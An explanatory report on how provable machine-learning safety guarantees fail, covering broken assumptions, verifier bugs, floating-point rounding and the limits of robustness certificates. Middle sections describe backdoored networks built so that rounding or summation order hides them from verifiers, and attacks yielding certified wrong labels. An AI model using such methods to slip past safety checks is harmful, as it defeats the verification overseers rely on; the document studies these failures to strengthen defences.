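# How provable safety guarantees in machine learning fail when their assumptions break

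## What a provable guarantee promises and what it takes for granted

A provable guarantee in machine learning is a theorem that a system has a stated property, given stated assumptions. For example, engineers might prove that no small change to a photograph will change the label a program gives it, or that a drone's controller will let it enter forbidden airspace on at most one flight in a million. Engineers value such theorems because a proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones nobody has tested. But a proof does not establish its own assumptions, which might include that future data will resemble past data or that the computer does its arithmetic exactly.

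So every guarantee has the form "if A, then the property holds", where A stands for all the assumptions together. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this out for machines that software controls, such as cars and aircraft. They separate an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which concerns a mathematical model m and the data x behind it, from an operational guarantee G, which concerns the real machine w in its real surroundings e. The assumption A connects the two:

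Ĝ(m, x) and A(w, e, m, x) ⇒ G(w, e)

A mathematician can prove Ĝ, but whether A is true depends partly on the world, so further work on the model cannot make it true.

When assumption A is false, the theorem is still correct, but it can't be used to decide whether the property holds. For example, a wooden bridge does not refute the sentence "if the bridge is steel, it carries ten tonnes", but the sentence doesn't help the driver of a ten-tonne lorry decide whether the wooden bridge will hold. Deciding whether the property holds requires other evidence.

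Assumptions are also easy to overlook. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. The papers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

### Robustness, coverage and shields

Someone can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier changes its answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Certified robustness is a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. This perturbation set usually contains every input within a fixed distance. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. If that distance is r\*, the method must establish a radius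 r smaller than r\*. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or other system, and a certificate is the output that declares the property proved for a particular input or system. A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true.

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into prediction sets meant to contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90%. A doctor might see "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of a single diagnosis. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple method for numerical predictions. The method fits a model on half the data, then measures how far each prediction misses on the other half, the calibration data. With the misses sorted from smallest to largest, the one about 90% of the way up the list sets the margin around every new prediction. A theorem guarantees that coverage,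 the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, is at least 90% on average, however bad the model. The theorem assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points does not change their joint distribution.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to act by trial and error, which can lead to crashes. Safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint on unsafe states or costs. A shield can enforce this constraint by blocking any action that a model of the environment classes as unsafe. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a soundness proof for a shield that limits the probability of reaching forbidden states. A shield depends on a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and on a specification, which defines mathematically which behaviours or effects are acceptable. Proposals for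 "guaranteed-safe AI" would combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to prove whole AI systems safe.

### Four ways a guarantee can disappoint

Sometimes the proof is wrong. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks and hid 206 inputs inside their perturbation sets on which the networks give the wrong answer. A verifier that declares robustness in such a case has proved something false. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each declared all nine cases proved in one of their two search modes. Both relied on the same library, which treated average pooling layers as if the window size always equalled the step between windows. In the test networks it didn't, and the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

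In other cases the mathematics is correct but an assumption is false. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example. A program learns from past traffic to predict congestion on a network link, and a theorem bounds its error on new data from the same distribution. The operator then uses the predictions to reroute traffic, which removes the old pattern of congestion and makes the predictions out of date. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was fitted or calibrated on and the data it is used on.

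Even when a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, the proved property may not be the one people wanted. ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn away from an approaching aircraft. An early prototype compressed its large table of rules into 45 neural networks, which became a popular test case for verifiers. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and closing. This property covers only one run of one network, but whether the aircraft collide depends on how they move afterwards and what the system advises a second later. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any began with the aircraft safely apart. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the system's advice and an intruder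 that only flies straight. Robustness certificates leave a similar gap because they can hold even when the network's label is wrong.

Finally, a bound can be true but too weak to use. Suppose a user of conformal prediction wants 90% coverage and has eight calibration cases. The method calls for the ninth-smallest calibration error (0.9 × (8 + 1) = 8.1, rounded up), but there are only eight. The only set that satisfies the theorem's conditions is then the set of all possible answers, which certainly contains the correct one. Generalization bounds, which cap a model's error on new data, have long had the same problem. According to *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024), bounds that grow with a network's width and depth are vacuous in most practical cases, meaning the cap is so high that any model would satisfy it. Progress includes a meaningful bound for the language model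 LLaMA 2, listed in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), though it applies to a heavily compressed copy and not to the original.

### Putting a number on the doubt

People who rely on a guarantee want the probability of failure. The theorem supplies at most the probability of failure given A. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, connect the two with a standard identity of probability theory, which they apply to calculations about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts:

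P(failure) = P(failure given A) × P(A) + P(failure given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a proof puts the failure rate at one in a million. The engineers have a 1% doubt about A, and they guess that if A is false the system fails 10% of the time. Then

P(failure) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the proved rate, and practically all of it comes from the case where A is false. If the engineers now improve the proof from one in a million to one in a billion, the total hardly moves. If they halve their doubt about A, the total halves.

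A figure like 1% comes mostly from judgement. Ord and colleagues look for rough reference points, such as an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones. They also argue that when the stated risk is tiny, doubt about the argument behind it nearly always raises the estimate, because a risk of one in a million can fall very little but rise a great deal. With a stated risk of 30%, the doubt could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion shrinks the doubt, so they don't think the exercise is hopeless.

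The chance of failure when A is false is usually even harder to estimate. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) uses the same identity for formally verified software, but avoids this estimate by assuming that software with any imperfection always fails. The probability of failure can then be no higher than the probability of imperfection. This bound is crude: in the example above, it would be about 1% instead of one in a thousand.

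A can include the verifier's soundness along with the other assumptions. Ord and colleagues do something close to this, since their A is "the argument is sound", which covers the calculations. A weak bound gives a large P(failure given A). A proof of the wrong property is harder to fit into the formula. If "failure" means a collision and the theorem is about single turn commands, the theorem provides no number for the formula, and checking A won't catch the mistake of using the proved rate anyway.

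The 10% in the example also shows that a broken assumption need not cause harm. A proof shows only that A is enough for the property, so the property may still hold when A is false. Angelopoulos and colleagues first state their coverage theorem for data points drawn independently from one distribution, then point out that exchangeability, a weaker condition, is enough. Some data that break the first assumption therefore still get the full guarantee. An assumption can also be false by too little to matter. Ord and colleagues note that Newtonian mechanics is wrong but adequate for a great many purposes. Rushby writes that other people found flaws in some of his formal specifications, and that none of the flaws invalidated a theorem.

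This kind of luck can run out, though. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries that contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The bug appears only when the list is very large, so ordinary use didn't reveal it.

### Three kinds of evidence

A false assumption and a system failure are therefore separate findings. The evidence in reports of failure varies a good deal in strength, so the rest of this report labels it as a constructed counterexample, a controlled experiment or an observation in use.

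A constructed counterexample is a case that researchers build or search for to make a guarantee fail. The hidden inputs in *SoundnessBench* are examples, as are Bak and Tran's collisions, which happened only in calculation. One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases and often reveals the fault, as it did with the average-pooling bug, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur. Zhou and colleagues used networks with between 10 and 75 input numbers, far smaller than anything in commercial use, because small networks let them test more verifiers. Passing such a test is also only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. PyRAT, another verifier they tested, made no false claims, but this shows only that these networks exposed no bug in it.

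*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes an experiment in which an AI agent attacked a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs. About 105 million runs produced four crashing inputs and no memory errors in the program's own code. The agent did find a memory error in the runtime that all Lean programs use, and a crash in a part of the program that no proof covered. Users should not expect failures at a rate of four in 105 million, because the attacking software generated its inputs to cause trouble.

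In a controlled experiment, researchers run many cases under known conditions and measure how often the guarantee fails, ideally both when the assumption is true and when it is false. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) tests a method that helps developers decide when to stop retraining a model in search of a fairer one. The method gives an upper bound on the expected gain from another round, and this bound should fail at most 5% of the time. When the method was given the exact distribution of results, the researchers saw fewer than ten violations, with 225,000 simulated runs for each combination of dataset and method. When it estimated the distribution from limited data, the violation rate rose significantly above 5%.

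This ties the failure to a particular assumption, which a single counterexample may not do, and it yields a rate, though only for the experiment. The researchers attribute the violations to their partly artificial data and expect the assumption to hold in typical practice. They may be right, but the experiment can't settle it. According to Rushby, a software failure rate measured in tests applies to real operation only if the test cases occur with exactly the same probabilities in both. Even then, he considers such measurement feasible only down to rates of about one in 10,000. For the one-in-a-billion rates that aviation requires, he cites a calculation that the tests could take 114,000 years.

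Observation in use means seeing a failure in a system that people were relying on. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of control software used imperial units and the software that received its output expected metric ones. The fault was a false assumption about an interface, and proofs about software rely on assumptions of the same sort, although no proof was involved in this case. Evidence like this is the hardest to dismiss as artificial. It is also the least tidy, because investigators have to reconstruct the cause afterwards and seldom know how many similar systems broke the same assumption without harm.

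## Exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range and works out how far each later quantity could vary. Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

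a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, x − 2)

The output is a − b, and the network answers "stop sign" if the output is positive. Let the perturbation set be every x from 1 to 3. Then 2x − 1 lies between 1 and 5, and so does a. Since x − 2 lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 5 − 0 = 5. The verifier can't rule out an output of exactly zero, so it can't issue a certificate.

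The output actually ranges only from 1 to 4. The method combined the smallest a with the largest b, but a is smallest at x = 1 and b is largest at x = 3. Branch and bound reduces this error by splitting the perturbation set into pieces. For x from 1 to 2, a is at least 1 and b is 0, so the output is at least 1. For x from 2 to 3, a is at least 3 and b is at most 1, so the output is at least 2. Together, these two bounds prove the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the yearly competition still work by bounding and splitting, though they use tighter bounds than plain intervals.

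A cheaper method looks only at how fast the network's output can change. Call the gap between the winning label's score and a rival's score the margin, m(x). A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d. As Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains, a certificate for every input within distance ε then needs only one comparison per rival label:

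m(x) > L × ε

If the margin is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.5, the margin can fall by at most 2.5, so the winning label keeps its lead. Because L has to hold for the whole input space, it overestimates how much the margin can fall around most inputs, and the check fails on many inputs that are robust.

Both arguments are correct for real numbers. Computers that run neural networks almost never use real numbers.

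### What rounding does to a sum

In floating point, a computer stores a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, has 24 significant digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The next number the format can store is 16,777,218, so the computer has to round 16,777,217, and under the usual rule it rounds down. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show how precision changes a result:

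2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1 in double precision

The order of the sum matters too. If the computer does the subtraction first (2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1), it gets 1 even in single precision. In exact arithmetic the order never matters, so the mathematical description of a network doesn't specify one. In practice the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. Processors that split a sum into parallel parts may also combine the parts in a different order between runs.

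Verifiers do their own calculations in floating point, which is a separate source of error. The well-known remedy is directed rounding, in which a program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value. Many verifiers don't do this. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lists among its limitations that most of its certificates come from double-precision calculations without directed rounding. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the verifier PyRAT uses directed rounding on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, because PyTorch, the library it uses there, offers no control over rounding.

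Even directed rounding doesn't solve the problem of order. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, where whole numbers above 2⁵³ are two apart:

| Order of the sum | Result in double precision | Interval with directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

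Both intervals contain the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. But suppose the verifier adds in the second order and the machine running the network adds in the first. The verifier then proves that the result is exactly 2⁵³ + 2, but the machine outputs 2⁵³.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

"Sound" can therefore mean two things, which Szász and colleagues distinguish. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce on the machine where it runs. Most soundness proofs establish only theoretical soundness.

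Researchers began to build counterexamples from this gap in 2021. Zombori and colleagues designed a network with a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes its answers, to cause numerical errors inside the optimization software that some verifiers rely on. In the same year, Jia and Rinard attacked ordinary networks. They used complete verifiers, which can prove every true property, to find inputs almost exactly the certified distance from the nearest change of label. At that distance, a rounding error can decide the answer. According to Murray, Jia and Rinard's counterexamples involved perturbations large enough to be meaningful, but Szász and colleagues note that the method works only if the verifier and the network use different precision. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) then showed that rounding can also invalidate certificates for linear classifiers, which are simple enough to have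 an exact formula for the certified radius.

Szász and colleagues went further and proved that the problem is general. It affects any machine that follows the standard rules for floating point and might add numbers in any order. For some inputs, a verifier that computes its intervals in a particular order can miss a result that the machine can produce, even with directed rounding. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest first doesn't prevent this. The verifier would be safe if it computed its bounds in the order that gives the most extreme result, but the researchers suspect that finding this order is computationally intractable in general.

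They also demonstrated the problem by adding neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. The output of these neurons depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic, much like the sums above, and controls a backdoor. One version labelled 98.11% of the test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, and another did the reverse. In three more versions, the backdoor depends on the order of summation. One of these, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

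The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them.

| The backdoor depends on | Tested environments where it opened | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of summation (easy for verifiers) | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of summation (harder) | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
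| Order of summation (hardest) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

DeepZ and DeepPoly, two of the verifiers that missed the first and last backdoors, are explicitly claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. They caught the third backdoor, but the researchers attributed this to luck because the intervals happened to be wide enough.

The precision result is the stronger of the two complete failures because its backdoor opened in practice, while the other opened in none of the eight environments. The researchers argue that verifiers should catch the second backdoor anyway, since nobody can easily list the orders of operations that a complex machine might use. All of these failures are constructed counterexamples that require an attacker who can alter the network and knows something about the machine that will run it. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger and checks it with a verifier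 might face such an attacker, but a company that trains its own networks is at less risk.

### A verified certifier and its counterexamples

The Lipschitz check is pessimistic, which leaves slack that could absorb rounding errors and make the check safer. Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has a formal proof that its code is correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself. But the proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge.

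Murray searched for pairs of inputs within a distance ε of each other, where the certifier marks the first as robust at ε but the running network gives the second a different label. The search found such pairs for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used to evaluate the certifier. These networks classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs. In each pair, the second input is so close to the boundary between two labels that rounding removes the tiny lead the winning label would have in exact arithmetic.

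These are constructed counterexamples too, and most are very small. In single precision, the format these networks normally use, each ε was far too small to matter in a picture. Murray also ran the networks in 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely, and found violations at distances large enough to matter. Violations still occurred in double precision, but they were much smaller.

The remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's version of the check is

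m̂(x) − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m̂(x) is the margin that the running network actually computes. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at the original input, and E₂ does the same for every other input within distance ε. To find them, the method goes through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it takes the worst error so far, multiplies it by the most that the layer can amplify it, and adds the new rounding error that the layer introduces. It also has to prove that no number grows too large for the format to store.

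Murray generated at least 30 counterexamples for each of eight combinations of network and format. The old check would have certified all of them, and the new check rejected every one. Murray then applied both checks to 10,000 ordinary test images per network in single precision:

| Images | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, including rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% |
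| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% |

The first two losses are modest, and the check takes less than 1.5 milliseconds per image. The third loss is large, but it doesn't mean that rounding would change the labels of a quarter of the photographs, because E₁ and E₂ are worst-case bounds. These bounds grow with the number of inputs, and the photographs have about four times as many inputs as the other images. Developers who certify a network before release can recover some of the loss by also running it in double precision and measuring the actual error at each test image. This raises the share of photographs that the network labels correctly and the method certifies to 25.57%, compared with 35.95% under exact arithmetic.

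The method fails at 16 bits. The worst-case error of a sum grows roughly with n × u, where n is the number of terms and u is the largest relative error from rounding one number. In single precision, u is about one in 17 million, so the worst-case error stays small even for a sum of 3,072 terms, as in the first layer of the photograph network. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, u is 1/256, so n × u is about 3 for the 784 terms in the first layer of the digit network. Murray excluded bfloat16 for this reason. In the other 16-bit format, float16, the method certified none of the ordinary test images. The real violations are largest in these low-precision formats, which developers have a strong reason to use because they make networks run faster.

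Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The theory still assumes that the network's activation functions introduce no rounding, as is true of ReLU, and it doesn't explicitly handle machines that depart from the standard rules for floating point.

### When the verifier has a bug

All these failures can happen even when a verifier works as its designers intended. Verifiers are also large programs with ordinary bugs, which users may find hard to notice. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but to show that a verifier wrongly declared a property proved, someone has to find a counterexample it missed.

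The 2023 competition included a set of problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, and no tool could find a counterexample to any of them. The verifier Marabou reported proving all of them. This result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues cite the case as a reason for building SoundnessBench, whose hidden counterexamples exposed the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

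To hide a counterexample, the researchers trained each network towards two conflicting goals. One part of the training pushed the network to give a wrong label at a chosen input, but only by a small margin. The other part made the network resist the usual searches for adversarial examples. The researchers then ran much stronger searches and discarded any counterexample they found. In two networks they examined, the remaining counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest input with the right label, on a scale where inputs run from −1 to 1.

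Marabou was the third verifier found to make false claims of robustness. On three of the networks, its 2023 version reported robustness in 29 of the 30 cases that had a hidden counterexample. Its developers suspect that its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver, caused the errors, but nobody has confirmed this. The 2024 version made no false claims, but it couldn't be run on two of the three networks because it doesn't support vision transformers.

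A search for counterexamples can also hide a bug. Most verifiers begin with a quick search and start the proof only if the search finds nothing. In a controlled experiment, Tsao and Talbot switched this search off and ran several verifiers on nine problems with known answers. α,β-CROWN then reported two false properties as proved on a CPU and one on a GPU. PyRAT reported two as proved on a GPU. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full set of 100 such problems in the 2025 competition, where it used other settings and its search was on. Nine problems are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results show that a good competition record can depend partly on the search rather than on the soundness of the proofs.

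### What the competitions measure

The competition, VNN-COMP, is the closest thing to a regular controlled experiment on verifiers. The organisers run every tool on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it.

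In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another because the two rounded differently, a problem they had not seen in earlier competitions. They therefore published two sets of results. The table of incorrect answers listed 62 from three tools when a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and 495 from five tools when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

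Most of these came from SobolBox, which samples many inputs and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. Without SobolBox the totals are 7 and 58. Some of the remaining 58 may not be real mistakes, because a tolerance can count a near-violation as a violation. For example, a verifier can correctly prove that an output stays above zero while another tool finds an input where the output comes within a millionth of zero.

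Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule that the organisers wrote for 2026. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the permitted set of inputs, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any rival tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the rival loses none. The organisers concede that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not settle which answer is right, because their reference software also rounds.

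Eight of the thirteen tools that entered appear in the 2026 table of incorrect answers. Agate has 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote. NeuralSAT has 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox two. CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, have one each. The runner-up, Vibecheck, has none, although its developers built it in two months by directing an AI coding tool.

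The number of false proofs could be higher or lower than these figures. The figures include cases where a tool correctly reported that a property fails but supplied no valid counterexample, as happened with Agate's bug. They leave out any false proof that no other tool refuted, which is why Marabou's 2023 result initially went undetected. Because the rules and problems changed, we can't tell from the 2025 and 2026 totals whether verifiers are becoming more reliable.

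Some errors can enter before the verifier starts. Developers usually write a network in one program, export it to a standard file format, and give that file to the verifier, while the finished product may run yet another version. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that someone can prove a property of one version while the system in use runs another. Similar gaps between a proof and running code affect formally verified software and methods for training on private data. Until 2026, the competition's language for stating properties also caused mismatches because it had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the language, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of it. A new edition has a formal grammar and shared reading software.

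### Repairs

One way to deal with bugs is to make the verifier produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Only the checker then has to be correct. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs for every claim that a property holds. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so these methods can't yet test most of the others. Another way is to prove the verifier itself correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for one component of a tool called VeRAPAk.

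Neither approach removes the assumption of exact arithmetic. Even if a checker confirms every step of a proof about real numbers, the network still rounds its calculations when it runs. Murray's counterexamples arose this way, even though the certifier's code had already been proved correct.

To remove that assumption, the proof has to describe the machine's arithmetic. If the machine always adds in the same known order, Szász and colleagues show that ordinary interval propagation is practically sound when it uses the same order, precision and rounding. Users would then have to keep the software, the hardware and even the batch size unchanged after verification. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Szász reported in February 2026 that two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, do this and catch the backdoors that earlier tools missed. The paper is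 still in preparation. A third option is to verify the program that actually runs, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Murray notes that such methods have severe difficulty with large networks.

Careful arithmetic can also be slow. Of the nine problems that Tsao and Talbot used, PyRAT's floating-point-sound mode solved one within five minutes. Their solver, JET, uses directed rounding on graphics processors and gave no wrong answers, but solved only two of the nine.

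The assumption of exact arithmetic is false, but it probably does little harm for a network that its owners trained themselves and run in single precision. The violations that Murray found in that setting are too small to matter in a picture. Developers can rule them out, but they lose anywhere from a negligible share to more than half of their certificates by doing so. The assumption is more dangerous if the network comes from an untrusted source or runs at 16 bits. Verifier bugs such as the pooling error don't depend on tiny distances, so their effects need not be small.

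None of these studies documents a case where rounding or a verifier bug invalidated a deployed system's certificate and caused harm. Such a case would be hard to recognise because the wrong answer would look like one of the network's ordinary mistakes. To trace it to rounding, investigators would have to repeat the original calculation on the same hardware, with the operations in the same order.

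## The set of input changes a robustness certificate covers

Even if the arithmetic is exact and the verifier has no bugs, a robustness certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set. For an image x, this set is usually a ball, which contains every image x′ whose distance from x is at most r:

B(x, r) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}

Researchers measure this distance in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many tiny changes can add up to a large distance.

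A certificate shows that the label is the same throughout the ball, but not that the label is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Researchers account for this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. They can measure this because they know the correct labels for their test images. Someone who runs the classifier on a new image gets only a label and a radius, and can't tell from these whether the label is correct.

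### Randomized smoothing

The methods in the previous section struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing copes better because it never looks inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved its standard guarantee. The guarantee applies to a "smoothed" classifier, whose answer is the label that the network gives most often when random noise disturbs the image. To certify one image, a program takes these steps:

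1. It makes 100 copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The program runs the network on the copies and notes the most common label.
2. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often the network gives that label.
3. From this count it calculates p, a lower bound on the label's true probability. The method allows a 0.1% chance that bad luck in the sampling makes this bound too high.
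4. If p is one half or less, it declines to answer. Otherwise it returns the label and a certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof assumes the worst network that could have produced the same vote. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves by d too. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, it falls from 90% to 61% when d is 0.5, and it reaches 50% when d is 0.64, beyond which another label could win.

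The theorem assumes nothing about the network, although rounding errors can still affect the calculation. Most networks are also more robust than the worst case it covers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest changes that alter a smoothed classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, these changes were typically 56% larger than the certified radius. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, they were 127% to 157% larger. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), a similar search on rotated digits found harmful changes at 3.4 times the certified radius on average.

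The certified radii are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified and correctly labelled 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening every value by a single step, which nobody would notice, produces an L2 distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.0 doesn't cover the change.

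### Altered images that earn certificates

The program draws the ball around the image it receives. If someone has already altered that image, the ball surrounds the altered version. The certificate can still help, because distance works both ways: if the alteration was smaller than R, the original image is also inside the ball and gets the same label. But to conclude that the label is right, a user has to assume three more things:

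- the alteration was smaller than R
- the classifier labels the original image correctly
- the alteration did not change what the right label is.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which produces images that look natural but lie well outside the certified ball around the original. The classifier gives these images a wrong label and certifies that label. In one case, it labelled a black swan as a hook.

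The researchers compared the average certified radius of these images with that of natural ones:

| Images | Noise σ | Natural images | Altered, mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

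On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii than natural ones at every noise level. The paper claims this holds for its results in general, but it does not hold at the two highest noise levels on ImageNet. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even the smaller radii would be hard to use as a warning sign. At σ = 0.50, the radii of natural and altered ImageNet images each have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a cut-off that rejected most altered images would also reject many natural ones.

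The problem also affects networks certified by CROWN-IBP, a relative of the interval method in the previous section, which Ghiasi and colleagues attacked too. When the perturbation set allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 33% of the altered images received a wrong label and a certificate. Only 28% to 29% of natural images received the right label and a certificate.

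Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificates remain technically correct, since every image within the certified radius of the altered image gets the same label. The theorem and the assumptions in its proof still hold. The mistake is to infer from the certificate that nobody has tampered with the image, or that the label is right. It is still fair to call the defence broken if people were relying on certificates to detect tampering.

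### When the right label changes inside the ball

A perturbation set can also be so large that it includes changes that alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Changes of that size can turn some digits into others. For example, changing a few strokes can make a 3 look like a 5, but a network certified for every change in the set must still answer "3".

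The researchers constructed such images within the certified distance and asked people to label them. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images made by a program and on only 12% of those made by hand. Its certificates were again correct, but the label they guaranteed was wrong wherever the network disagreed with people.

A larger certified radius isn't always better, because it can cover changes that alter an image's correct label. This is mainly a problem for simple pictures such as digits, where researchers can certify large radii. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced the animal in two ImageNet photographs with a piece of fruit, the L2 distances were 19 and 22, far beyond the radii that Cohen and colleagues certified. A distance measure that always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues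 prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

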